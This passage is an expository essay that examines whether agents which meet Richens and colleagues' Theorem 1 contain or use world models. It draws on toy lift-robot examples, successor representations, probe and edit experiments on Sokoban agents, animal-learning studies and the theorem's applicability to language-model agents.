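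## Whether an extractable model is contained in the agent

An observer who distrusts the robot's answers could open the robot up and look for the figure inside. Theorem 1 seems to guarantee that there is something to find. Richens and colleagues draw that conclusion at the end of their paper, in three steps:

- A competent agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, to within the stated error.
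- The agent's internal workings determine its policy.
- Therefore the internal workings contain a world model.

They apply this to neural networks. Because the policy is a function of the network's activations (the activity of its units as it runs), they conclude that the activations must encode a world model.

### What the premises support

If an observer extracts an estimate of 0.3 from one robot and 0.6 from another, the robots must differ internally, because identical workings would produce identical choices and therefore identical estimates. So if "contain" means only that the information is present, an agent contains any model that can be extracted from it. A railway timetable likewise contains the answer to which two trains pass each other closest to noon, although no line gives the answer and working it out might take an afternoon.

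The inference fails if "contain" means that the robot stores the figure in a form that a simple procedure can read. The premises don't limit how much work it takes to get the figure from the robot's internals. The only method they guarantee is to run the robot on the probe goals, note its first actions and do the arithmetic, which the observer could do without opening the robot.

Richens and colleagues titled the conference version of their paper *General agents need world models*, and later changed "need" to "contain". The new title makes a weaker claim, since an agent can contain a model it doesn't need, but it also makes it easier to imagine a stored object. Under either title, they make no claim about the model's "specific use (e.g. for planning)". Others use "contain" in a weaker sense that doesn't imply a stored object. Cifuentes writes that less general agents contain enough information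 to compute a model, and *Math for AI safety* explains "contain" as meaning that the policy alone determines the transition probabilities.

While the robot considers one goal, its activity only has to settle whether to press or wait. A figure like 0.3 comes from choices about many goals, so whatever stays the same from goal to goal determines it. In a neural network, that is mainly the weights, the connection strengths fixed by training. The argument therefore does not show that anyone could find 0.3 in the activations at a given moment.

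It also matters what we count as part of the agent. If the robot sends each goal to the lift company's computer and follows the reply, the 0.3 may exist only in that computer. The premise is then true only if the computer counts as part of the robot.

### Four robots

An observer could compute the figure 0.3 from any of the following four robots.

The first robot is a giant lookup table, with a row for every combination of goal and history and an action in each row. For the ten-press probe goals, the rows for k = 0, 1 and 2 contain "wait" and the later ones contain "press", so the extraction procedure returns 0.3. No row contains the lift's reliability. Whoever filled in the rows correctly must have known that figure, copied a robot that did, or been extraordinarily lucky. A model may well have been necessary somewhere, then, but it need not be in this robot. Li and colleagues describe a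 similar program, which perfectly predicts the next position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves so far, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

Another robot stores the four transition probabilities, including the 0.3, and plans with them. Nobody would dispute that this robot contains a world model. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment were of this kind.

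A third robot is identical to the planner except that it keeps the probabilities encrypted, with the key on a separate chip. It makes the same choices. Without the key, the stored data look like noise, but anyone who inspected the robot's working memory while it was planning would find the decrypted 0.3. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, could prevent even this, so that only the final choice ever appeared in readable form.

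The last robot stores a successor representation, an idea Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, and has no forecast of the next step. For each pair of states, the representation gives the expected number of visits to one state after starting in the other, with later visits counting for less.

Suppose that the lift behaves a little differently from before and, once it has arrived, is still there at the next step half the time. The robot always presses. From a shut door, the next state is a shut door with probability 0.7 and the lift with probability 0.3. From the lift, each has probability 0.5. Write P for the matrix with these two rows. If each step of delay halves the value of a visit (γ = 0.5), the expected visits are

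M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit that the robot is making now. The result is:

| Starting from | Discounted visits to the shut door | Discounted visits to the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Door shut | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Lift there | 0.56 | 1.44 |

The robot can learn these four numbers without estimating P. Each time it moves, it adjusts its forecast for the state it left towards one visit to that state plus half its forecast for the state it reached. It can use the same numbers for many goals by multiplying them by the rewards and adding the results. For example, if the robot earns 1 for every step at which the lift is there, pressing all the time is worth 0.33 from a shut door.

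Rearranging the formula for M gives

P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ.

The inverse of M has rows (0.65, −0.15) and (−0.25, 0.75). Subtracting it from I leaves (0.35, 0.15) and (0.25, 0.25), and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). This recovers P exactly, yet the robot stores neither 0.7 nor 0.3, and each number it stores depends on both rows of P. If pressing worked with probability 0.6 instead, all four stored numbers would change, to 1.43, 0.57, 0.48 and 1.52.

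These four numbers describe only a robot that always presses, so we can't learn anything about waiting from them. A fuller table would also include forecasts for waiting once and then always pressing. From a shut door, these would be 1.83 and 0.17, which is one visit to the shut door plus half of the first row. Reversing this calculation would show that waiting never brings the lift.

Unlike the other three, this robot falls outside Theorem 1. It could not work out how to answer a probe goal by multiplying its forecasts by rewards, because the goal depends on a count of arrivals that the two states do not record. The observer gets the 0.3 from the robot's memory, not its choices.

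### How much of the work the extractor does

With 840 presses, an observer who halves the range each time needs only ten of the robot's first actions to find its switching point. Each action is a choice between pressing and waiting, so together they carry at most ten bits. The observer supplies the list of states, the language for stating goals, the convention that pressing means "few", and the binomial arithmetic. One might suspect that the model is in the extraction procedure rather than in the robot.

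We can check this by applying the same procedure to different robots. It returns 0.6 for a competent robot from a building where the lift comes six times in ten, and 0 for a broken robot that always presses. Since the procedure is the same, the difference must come from the robots. Richens and colleagues contrast this fixed procedure with the usual way of finding models inside neural networks, in which researchers train a small program called a probe to read some feature from the network's activations. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both.

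The list of states is a more serious difficulty. In the warehouse with a passenger lift and a goods lift, an observer whose list includes only "a lift is there" would recover a single chance of 0.5 and never learn that there were two lifts. The robot must accept goals in the observer's terms, so it must respond to the observer's distinctions, but it may also make others. *Math for AI safety* raises the question of whose variables the recovered model uses, and points to John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that predict equally well must translate into one another. If those conditions don't hold, the observer may get accurate probabilities for a division of the world that the robot does not use.

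### Tests for a contained model

Li and colleagues require the function that reads a model from a network's internal state to be simple, such as a weighted sum of the activations. If any function were allowed, an internal state that merely copied the input would count as containing everything that could be calculated from it.

Li and colleagues designed this test for the current state of the world, so it needs some adjustment for transition probabilities. Because the lift's 0.3 never changes, a function that ignored the robot and always returned 0.3 would pass. The test is informative only if the probability varies. The observer could train many robots at lifts of different reliability, or use one robot that has to learn from experience how reliable each new lift is, and require the same simple function to return the right probability each time.

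The planner passes easily, because the function only has to read one cell of its memory. The lookup table fails if the function's input is only the entry the robot looks up for a single goal, since that entry is just "press" or "wait". If the input is the whole table, the function can count the waits in the ten rows for ten presses and divide by ten, which gives 0.3. A weighted sum can do that, so whether the lookup table passes depends on how much of the robot the function takes as input.

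Whether the robot with the successor representation contains a model depends on which functions we call simple. With two states, the 0.3 is 0.33 / (2 − 0.33 − 0.56), which is a short formula but not a weighted sum. With 20 states, extracting the model would require inverting a matrix of 400 numbers. A computer can do this instantly, but a researcher who allowed only weighted sums would report that the robot had no model. Li and colleagues require researchers to choose the class of simple functions beforehand, but the definition doesn't make any one choice correct.

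They also add conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. A model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the network's input. Suppose a robot in a new building receives a record of the last hundred presses. The average of that record is a weighted sum of its entries, so finding the 0.3 in the robot's activations would show only that the robot had kept the information in the record. Li and colleagues give a real example from language. Counts of which words occur near each other contain rough linear models of relations such as country and capital, even before a network processes them.

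A model is "emergent" if no equally simple function can read it from the output. By this definition, a robot that announces how reliable the lift is doesn't have an emergent model of that reliability. If a robot instead answers probe goals, we can't recover the lift's reliability from a single choice, but by Theorem 1 we can recover it from all the choices together. A model of the transition probabilities can therefore be emergent only if we look at one output at a time.

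The encrypted model is the hardest case for such a test, since no simple function of the stored data will return 0.3. But the robot has the key and can decrypt an entry almost instantly. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposes measuring how explicit information is by how much the creature itself must compute to grasp it. "The fifth root of 3125" represents 5 less explicitly than the numeral does, but someone who has memorised the powers of five hardly notices the difference. By Kirsh's measure, the encrypted figure is almost explicit for the robot but far from explicit for an observer without the key. A failed probe may therefore show only that researchers cannot read a model that the agent reads easily.

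In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways a system can have information. The information is explicit if the system holds an expression of it that the system can read, implicit if it follows from something explicit, and tacit if the system's way of working embodies it. A pocket calculator has information about sums tacitly, because it adds correctly without storing any facts about them. On this scheme the planner and the encrypted robot both have the 0.3 explicitly. The successor representation has it implicitly, because it follows from the four stored numbers and γ. The lookup table is closer to the calculator, because the 0.3 doesn't follow from its rows unless we also assume that the rows are good answers.

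Even if the agent stores the figure explicitly, it may not know it in the everyday sense. Steiner, in *Mental Explicitness*, separates representations in a system from representations for the system, and notes that most of what the human visual system processes never becomes an object of explicit knowledge. The planner might likewise be unable to report the 0.3.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth instead describes a world model as a separate component that takes in observations, answers queries from a planning component, and has no other informative contact with the rest of the system. The planner has such a component. So does the encrypted robot, because its stored data, key and decryption routine together answer the question "how likely is the lift?" The lookup table has no such component. The successor representation is a separate component, but it answers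 queries about total future visits under one way of behaving. Whether it counts depends on which queries a world model has to answer, which Wentworth leaves open.

He also says he will give no credit, as solutions to his problem, to proofs of behavioural equivalence or proofs that assume an environment without hidden states. He wrote this before Richens and colleagues published, but Theorem 1 would fail on both counts. This is not a criticism of the theorem, which was meant to prove something else.

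Requiring the model to be a separate part of the agent can also exclude agents that do use models. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a planner that never stores one. In the lift example, the robot would start with some plan and a record of past presses. It would repeatedly guess the chance that a press brings the lift, check how well the guess fits the record, adjust the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if the guess were right, and forget the guess. Guesses that fit the record better get more weight. If the record shows 30 arrivals in 100 presses, a guess of 0.3 gets about 3,700 times as much weight as a guess of 0.5. The robot ends up with the same plan as if it had first worked out what to believe about the lift and then planned, but it never stores that overall belief.

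Another commenter reasonably asked whether this is just a more roundabout way of modelling. The robot does handle candidate models, and the record it keeps determines the 0.3, but its memory contains no settled estimate. Flint concedes that the method generally needs more computation, and suggests that the interesting result would be a proof that the most efficient planners must keep modelling and planning separate.

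### Whether a table could be small enough

However, nobody could build the lookup table. Even in the lift environment, the number of goals of depth three has more than 33,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A physical robot competent at all those goals cannot store a row for each, so it must calculate its answers from something smaller.

This is a good argument, but it adds the premise that the agent is small. Theorem 1 is about policies, which are mathematical functions and have no size. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, grants that any successful policy could have a lookup-table version. He suggests excluding such tables either by limiting the length of the agent's program or by requiring success in a wider range of environments, because any finite table will eventually lack a row for the agent's situation.

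Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculates the minimum length of a lookup table, which must have an entry for every input and every output however it is compressed. If the table lists T goals and half the answers are "press", the minimum is T log₂(2T) + 2T bits. A one-megabyte program that answers about 372,000 goals correctly is therefore too short to be such a table. An observer must know the program's length to apply this test, and cannot learn it from the program's choices alone.

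The bound also assumes that the table stores the goals themselves. A robot could instead convert each goal into the address of its answer, and then a megabyte would hold eight million answers at one bit each. Readers of the post raised similar cases, and Harwood agreed that ruling out a table anywhere in the program would require relying on the number of distinct outputs. The lift robot has only two outputs, so this version of the argument establishes almost nothing. Ruling out a pure table also doesn't show what the program does contain. It might compute some other function that happens to agree on every goal tested.

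The argument from size also needs far more goals than the theorem does. The lift environment has eight transitions, and estimating each one with 840 presses takes 840 probe goals. A table of the correct first actions for all these goals would occupy 6,720 bits, less than a kilobyte. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, it would occupy about 210 kilobytes. Such a table, plus a routine for returning to the right state and trying again, would be competent at every goal from which the observer extracts the model. A set of goals large enough to make a table impossible would be too large for anybody to test, so competence at all of them has to be assumed or extrapolated.

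A limit on size makes a stored figure more likely. The 840 answers about pressing the lift button reduce to one rule, "press if k is at least 252", and 252/840 is 0.3. If the observer may choose any number of presses from 1 to 840, the table needs 353,220 answers, all of which could be computed from the figure 0.3 and the binomial formula. Altair expects compression to work this way, so that whatever shortens the table becomes the structure of the shorter program.

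But a short program could store the chance of failure, 0.7, or the odds, or a record of past presses, and do equally well. For a robot that always presses, the successor representation has exactly as many entries as the matrix P, so size gives no reason to expect the robot to store one rather than the other. *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* does draw a conclusion about structure from behaviour. It treats policies as finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of internal states, and proves that those meeting certain standards of robustness must share a structural feature. This shows more about an agent's internal structure than Theorem 1 does, but the shared feature need not be a stored table of transition probabilities.

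## Whether the agent uses the model

Finding the figure 0.3 in the lift robot's memory, even in a form that anybody could read, would not show that the robot uses it to choose actions. The robot might log every press for the maintenance team, keep a running average, and take its actions from a table that doesn't depend on the log. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one part of a network's internal state contains a model but the layers that produce the output read only the other part.

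A robot uses its model if altering the model would change its choices in the way that the altered model predicts. If someone overwrites 0.3 with 0.6, a robot that plans with the figure should switch from waiting to pressing at six arrivals instead of three on the ten-press probe goals. It should also stop taking the four-step stairs, because it would now expect calling and riding the lift to take 2.7 steps on average, down from 4.3. The robot with the log would behave as before. A change that the altered model doesn't predict, such as driving in circles, would show only that the edit had broken something.

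A robot's choices can also come from a model that it no longer has. Suppose it spends a night planning with the four transition probabilities, writes down the best first action for each probe goal, and then deletes the probabilities. In the morning it makes the same choices as a robot that still plans, so an observer can still extract 0.3 from its choices, but it no longer stores any probabilities to overwrite. Researchers call the overnight work background planning, and distinguish it from decision-time planning, in which the agent consults a model when it chooses.

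Even an agent designed to learn a model may not depend on it much. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested such agents. They gave each model a recorded sequence of actions and compared the internal state it predicted with the one it inferred from what actually happened, where 100 per cent means perfect agreement. In a task of swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, an agent called TD-MPC2, working from camera images, scored 30 per cent after ten steps. Supplying the true velocities raised the score to 81 per cent but hardly changed the agent's reward. The researchers suggest that the parts of the agent that choose actions and estimate values may make up for the model's errors. The agent may still use its model for the next step or two, but the result shows that success is poor evidence that an agent is using an accurate model.

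### Changing the world and watching the next choice

Psychologists faced this problem with animals, whose memories they could not overwrite. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats learn a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, rats that ran into the block on the short path mostly went back and took the long one, as if they knew that the medium path was blocked too. A rat falling back on its next-best habit would have tried the medium path.

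Another kind of test changes the value of an outcome. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while giving them another kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the lever's food and others averse to the free food by pairing that food with an injection that made them ill. When the lever was returned, the first group pressed it less than the second. The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not have learned from pressing that the result was now unpleasant. They must have connected the lever with that particular food. Adams later found that rats reacted this way after 100 rewarded presses but kept pressing after 500. Long practice had apparently produced a habit that no longer depended on what the lever delivered.

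Both tests look at the first choice after the change, before the animal can learn by trial and error. To see what they can tell apart, suppose the warehouse robot's charger is in an upstairs storeroom. The lift leads to an east landing and the stairs to a west landing, and the lift is quicker. Each landing has a door into the storeroom. In one test, somebody moves the charger to the west landing and tells the robot. In the other, somebody carries the robot to the east landing, where it finds the door locked, and then puts it back on the ground floor.

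| What the robot stores | Charger moves to the west landing | East door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| A single habit | Takes the lift | Takes the lift |
| A table with a row for each goal | Takes the stairs, if that goal has a row | Takes the lift |
| Successor representation | Takes the stairs | Takes the lift |
| A model that it plans with | Takes the stairs | Takes the stairs |

With the successor representation, which stores expected future visits to each place, the robot passes the first test because it only has to combine its old forecasts with the new value. It fails the second because finding the locked door changes its forecast for the east landing but not its forecast for the ground floor, which still includes reaching the storeroom by lift. To correct that forecast, the robot has to make the trip again or replay remembered steps while idle. Replay would let it pass without ever planning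 with a model. It can also fail the first kind of test if the new value calls for different behavior later on, because its forecasts describe only its old behavior. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people, too, adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes.

Changing the value of an outcome is a weak test of whether the agents in Theorem 1 use a model, because for them it is the same as being given another goal, and a large enough lookup table can respond to that immediately. Blocking a route is a better test, but an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without passing it. The theorem assumes a fixed environment, so a robot could be perfect at every goal in the original warehouse and still keep taking the lift after the door it leads to has been locked.

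### Editing the plans of a Sokoban player

Researchers can inspect and edit an artificial agent's internal state. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible.

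The agent, a DRC, is a recurrent network with three layers, each of which updates its memory three times before every move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The designers included no component intended as a model, and the agent learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. It solves 97.3 per cent of levels it has not seen before.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan square by square. They trained linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activity, to predict two facts about each square from the agent's memory: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, if it ever does either. For box pushes, probes that read a three-by-three patch of the middle layer scored 0.93 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same kind of probe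 scored only 0.40 to 0.42 when it read the board itself, so the agent's network had done most of the computation needed to predict where the boxes would go.

Across the whole board, the decoded arrows look like routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched several of these routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some early routes were impossible, for instance because the agent could not get behind a box to push it, and the agent replaced them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes became better predictions of what it later did.

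The extra time also improved its play. In one set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor for good. The agent solved at least half of these levels without pausing when the corridor was two squares long, but had to stand still for three steps to do the same when it was fourteen squares long. A search that works back along the corridor would also take longer in longer corridors.

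To find out whether the routes caused the agent's moves, the researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short route or a long one. Left alone, it always took the shorter option. At each step they then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one until the agent had set off. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the whole level the long way round. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size:

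| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe pattern | Agent's path, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns did surprisingly well on average, but their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across patterns. The probe patterns worked consistently. Edits could also help the agent. Without time to think, it solved none of 200 corridor levels, but it solved some when the researchers wrote into its memory that it would step into the corridor or push the near box aside.

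### Planning, a model, or both

These results are good evidence that the agent plans, since it forms routes, revises bad ones and acts on the result. However, Bush and colleagues define planning loosely, as choosing actions by forming plans and evaluating their predicted consequences, by any method. Their edits changed the agent's intentions, or perhaps its forecasts of its own behaviour. Showing that the agent uses a world model would require an edit that changes what it expects a push to do, and none of these edits did that.

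The evidence for a model is indirect. If the agent rejects a route because there is no room behind a box, something in its network has to reflect how pushing works. Bush and colleagues also ran a version of Tolman's test by adding or removing a wall in the middle of a game. In the examples they show, the agent found a new route in all five games with an added wall and in three of the five with a removed wall. But the agent can see the walls, so it doesn't need to remember the change, and it had trained on 900,000 levels with different layouts. The researchers believe their examples support the hypothesis that the agent plans by applying a learned search to a learned, "implicit" model of its environment. They use "implicit model" to mean that the agent's representations can lay out future actions and predict the consequences that matter.

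Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to finding one. They studied another network with the same design and could read its plans without probes. In 59 of its 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, high activity on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of a few directions. Resetting these channels, so that they could not carry information from one step to the next, cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent. Resetting the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because resetting a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3 per cent.

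They then looked at the weights that connect these channels. If the channel for pushing right is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, so they encode where a box ends up after a push to the right. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative activity, which stops the route and can travel back along it to cancel a plan that leads to a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a transition model, which is fair because it covers the movements that matter for routes. The network learned it although it was trained only to choose moves and estimate future reward, not to predict the next position.

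They also showed that the agent depends on these weights. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. When they removed the connections through which rival directions suppress each other, two equally good routes stayed active at once. A more direct test of whether the agent uses the model would be to change the weights so that they represented a push to the right as moving a box two squares, and see whether the agent planned accordingly.

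Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but they don't establish whether agents in general learn to plan. Sokoban suits this kind of search unusually well, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. It also involves no chance, so none of this work shows an agent using a probability like the lift's 0.3. The Sokoban agent has only one task, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it. An agent can evidently learn and use part of a model without being competent at many goals.

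### The objection that edits assume what they test

Richens and colleagues object in general to evidence from internal edits. Researchers edit a supposed world model inside a network and count it as real if the agent's behaviour changes consistently, as though the world had changed. Given Richens and Everitt's theorem, requiring such consistency comes close to assuming a causal model, so using it to prove that one exists "risks circular reasoning".

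The researchers could reply that their method is not circular, because it measures consistency instead of assuming it and could have proved them wrong. Their method did not guarantee that the pattern for "never" would send the agent the long way round, and at the first layer the edits to a box's route failed 44 per cent of the time. Bush and colleagues also tested a rival idea, that the agent stores a list of its moves up to ten steps ahead. They rejected this idea because probes for such a list did only a little better on the agent's memory than on the board.

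The edits also differ from the changes in the theorem. Richens and Everitt change the world, tell the agent, and require it to choose well in the changed world. Bush and colleagues change the agent's internal state but not the board, and the agent then does worse, taking a long route when a short one is open. Its behaviour fits its altered state but not the actual board. Bush and colleagues neither assume nor find low regret in a changed world.

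The objection has more force against the labels that researchers give to what they edit. With enough possible edits, somebody could find one that produced the desired behaviour and only then call it "the robot's estimate of the lift". Researchers can guard against this by fixing the label using one set of observations and testing it on another. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary levels and made their edits in levels designed for the purpose. For the lift robot, a single edit meant to write in 0.6 should move the switch to six arrivals in ten presses and to about 101 in 168, and should send the robot to the lift instead of the stairs. All three results together would be hard to explain unless the robot treated that part of its memory as the lift's reliability.

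A failed edit proves less than a successful one, because the robot might keep a second copy of the figure, or the edit might have pushed its activity into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Bush and colleagues found that edits worked less well when the added patterns were too strong.

### What behaviour alone can settle

An observer who can't look inside an agent has to judge it by how quickly and how generally it responds to change. Suppose the warehouse has twenty corridors, which gives 1,048,576 possible layouts of open and closed corridors. A screen shows which corridors are closed, and the robot takes the best route at the first attempt in 1,000 randomly chosen layouts. A table that held the right answer for 99 per cent of the layouts, and failed on the rest, would pass this test about four times in 100,000. The robot therefore either has a nearly complete table for every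 starting point and destination, or works out its routes from something smaller that reflects how the corridors connect. A small robot would not have room for the table.

How long the robot takes is further evidence. A robot that works out routes should take longer when the route is longer or the closure is further away, like the Sokoban agent at its corridors, while looking up a move in a table takes the same time for any layout. But a table could also contain instructions to pause, and a planner that searched everywhere in parallel might show no delay.

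Even a perfect record is consistent with several kinds of robot. One might send every question to another computer. Another might be like the planner that Alex Flint described in a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, which uses many candidate models but never keeps one. Some lookup table would also produce any given finite list of choices, and the choices alone cannot rule it out without a limit on the robot's size. A robot that has planned every route so far also need not plan the next one, just as the rats that Adams trained for longest presumably pressed the lever for the food at first, before it became a habit.

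## Whether the theorems apply to language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies usually then train it to follow instructions, and many run it as an agent, with a program that sends the model's commands to a terminal or browser and returns the results. No part of the network is set aside to model the world. Bush and colleagues asked whether a Sokoban player, which also had no such part, had formed a model. A language model handles thousands of kinds of task instead of one, so it looks much more like the agents in Theorem 1 than the Sokoban player does.

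### Imitation or a model of what produced the text

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they produce plausible text without understanding it. According to Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks that language models lack grounding, planning and contact with the physical world, and wants to build systems around world models instead. Li and colleagues cite both Bender and LeCun for the view that a network superficially mimics its training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models have no stable model of the world that they can keep up to date, and points to their illegal chess moves as a symptom.

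Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) mention a theoretical reason to expect this: a system that interacted optimally with an environment would come to encode a model of it. But no language model interacts optimally with anything very complicated.

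These people partly disagree about different things. Bender is concerned with meaning, which a good world model might not supply. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. A model that tracked every domino would predict this, but could explain it only by pointing to neighbouring dominoes that didn't fall either. The real explanation is that 641 is prime. LeCun's complaint is about predicting what actions do, which is closer to the subject of the theorems.

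Richens and colleagues connect their theorem to language models. Researchers had suggested that hidden world models might explain why large networks acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. The theorem offers a mechanism, since a network that has to do well at many training tasks must learn how its environment works and can then use that knowledge for other tasks. This can describe only part of a language model's training, because most of that training consists of predicting text, with no goals to achieve. The mechanism fits the later stages better, when developers reward the model for completing tasks.

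*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates the environments other agents work in. It cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and uses this to motivate building one. Richens and colleagues also think their result favours explicit models. But if the theorem applied to today's language-model agents, they would already have world models without anyone building one for them.

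### Text, proofs, code and the physical world

Whether the theorem applies depends on what we take the environment to be. *From Tokens to States* (2026) takes it to be text, which is the simplest choice. The state is the text so far, an action is a token, and the environment adds that token to the end. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires that the agent can return to earlier states, and the text never gets shorter. Even if the theorem did apply, we would learn nothing from it, because every transition has probability 0 or 1, and anyone who knows what "add to the end" means already has a perfect world model.

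Agents that use tools act on something outside the text. One example is a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof and lists what remains to be proved. Another is a code repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. These meet the theorem's conditions to different degrees:

| Environment | Fixed rules | Return to earlier states | Agent sees the whole state |
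|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof assistant | Yes | Yes, by undoing steps | Yes |
| Code repository | Mostly | Mostly, with version control | No, only the files it opens |
| Physical world | No | Often not | No |

None of the four is strictly finite, but a limit on memory makes the first three finite for practical purposes.

Researchers often describe language-model agents in the theorem's terms without checking these conditions. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the agent as a policy in a Markov decision process whose state is whatever the agent has just observed. But if two repositories differ only in a file that the agent hasn't opened, the same command can have different results in what counts as the same state. The command's "transition probability" would then depend on how often the agent works in each repository, and would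 change if the agent's assignments changed.

Cifuentes's version of the theorem covers hidden states and agents that choose at random, as language models do when they sample their output. But it assumes the agent has unlimited time, and real agents run out of steps, money or room in their context window.

Language models more easily meet the condition that the agent takes goals as input. A model that has only learned to continue text has no input for a goal, but an instruction-following model accepts any goal a person can write down, including the probe goals.

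The last condition, competence relative to the best possible agent, is hard to check for the lift because the tester needs to know the 0.3. It is easier to check in a proof assistant or a repository, where almost nothing happens by chance. If a task there is solvable, the best possible chance of success is 1, so the tester can measure the agent's failure rate by giving it the same task many times. But the theorem needs one failure rate that covers every goal, and an agent that always fails at one solvable goal has a failure rate of 1. Lu and colleagues assume that no general agent performs uniformly well, so they certify single transitions.

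Benchmarks of agents support that assumption. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) report in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that agents succeed at no more than half of the easy tasks in TRIP-Bench and fewer than a tenth of those in its hard subsets. Tasks in this benchmark can take more than 150 tool calls. They also point out that a single success score doesn't show which part of an agent failed. Two agents could have the same score even though one misremembered an earlier result and the other kept repeating a failed command.

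### What long software tasks and proofs imply

By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures, with proofs that a computer can check line by line. These results don't by themselves show the long-horizon competence that Theorem 1 assumes, because a goal's depth is its number of sub-goals, not the time it takes. The goal "eventually the tests pass" has depth one, even if reaching it takes a team a month.

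The theorem's standard is also very easy to meet for such goals, because it ignores time. If an agent can always return to any earlier version of the files, even random edits will eventually make the tests pass. A real software agent is impressive because it makes them pass within hours.

A rougher argument does show that the agent knows a lot. Suppose that fixing a bug takes one particular line of 40 characters, each chosen from about 100. There are about 10⁸⁰ possible lines, and an agent that ran the tests a thousand times could rule out only a thousand of them by trial and error. Error messages help, but most of the narrowing must come from what the agent knows about the programming language and the project. This is like the argument about the robot that found its way through a thousand randomly chosen layouts of corridors. The argument about the bug gives no error bound, and it doesn't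 show which facts the agent knows.

The agent also doesn't have to predict what its commands will do, because it can run them, read the results and undo the changes. Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model fits a terminal better than it fitted a robot collecting soda cans, because a terminal returns results in seconds and mistakes do little harm. An agent using a proof assistant can likewise propose a step, see whether the program accepts it, and go back if it doesn't.

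A probe goal takes this option away, because the agent has to commit itself first. For example, the agent could be told to do one of two things:

- create an empty file called A now, and later run a certain script on the original files and have the tests pass; or
- create an empty file called B now, and later run the same script on the original files and have the tests fail.

An agent with any failure rate below 1 on this goal must know what the script does before running it. One attempt is enough because the script's result never varies, and the error bound in Theorem 1 is zero for deterministic transitions. The theorem would therefore give exact results from shallow goals in software and mathematics if somebody established competence at goals like this one, but success at ordinary programming tasks doesn't establish that competence.

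Even then, the agent's choices would reveal what scripts do to files or which steps a proof assistant accepts, but not whether the agent knows how a cup falls, which is closer to what LeCun has in mind. Richens and colleagues expect competent agents to be limited to domains where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and plan far ahead, and think that agents elsewhere will have to learn as they go. The recent successes fit this expectation reasonably well, since proof assistants and repositories have stable rules and give quick feedback.

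### Othello and the test of consistency

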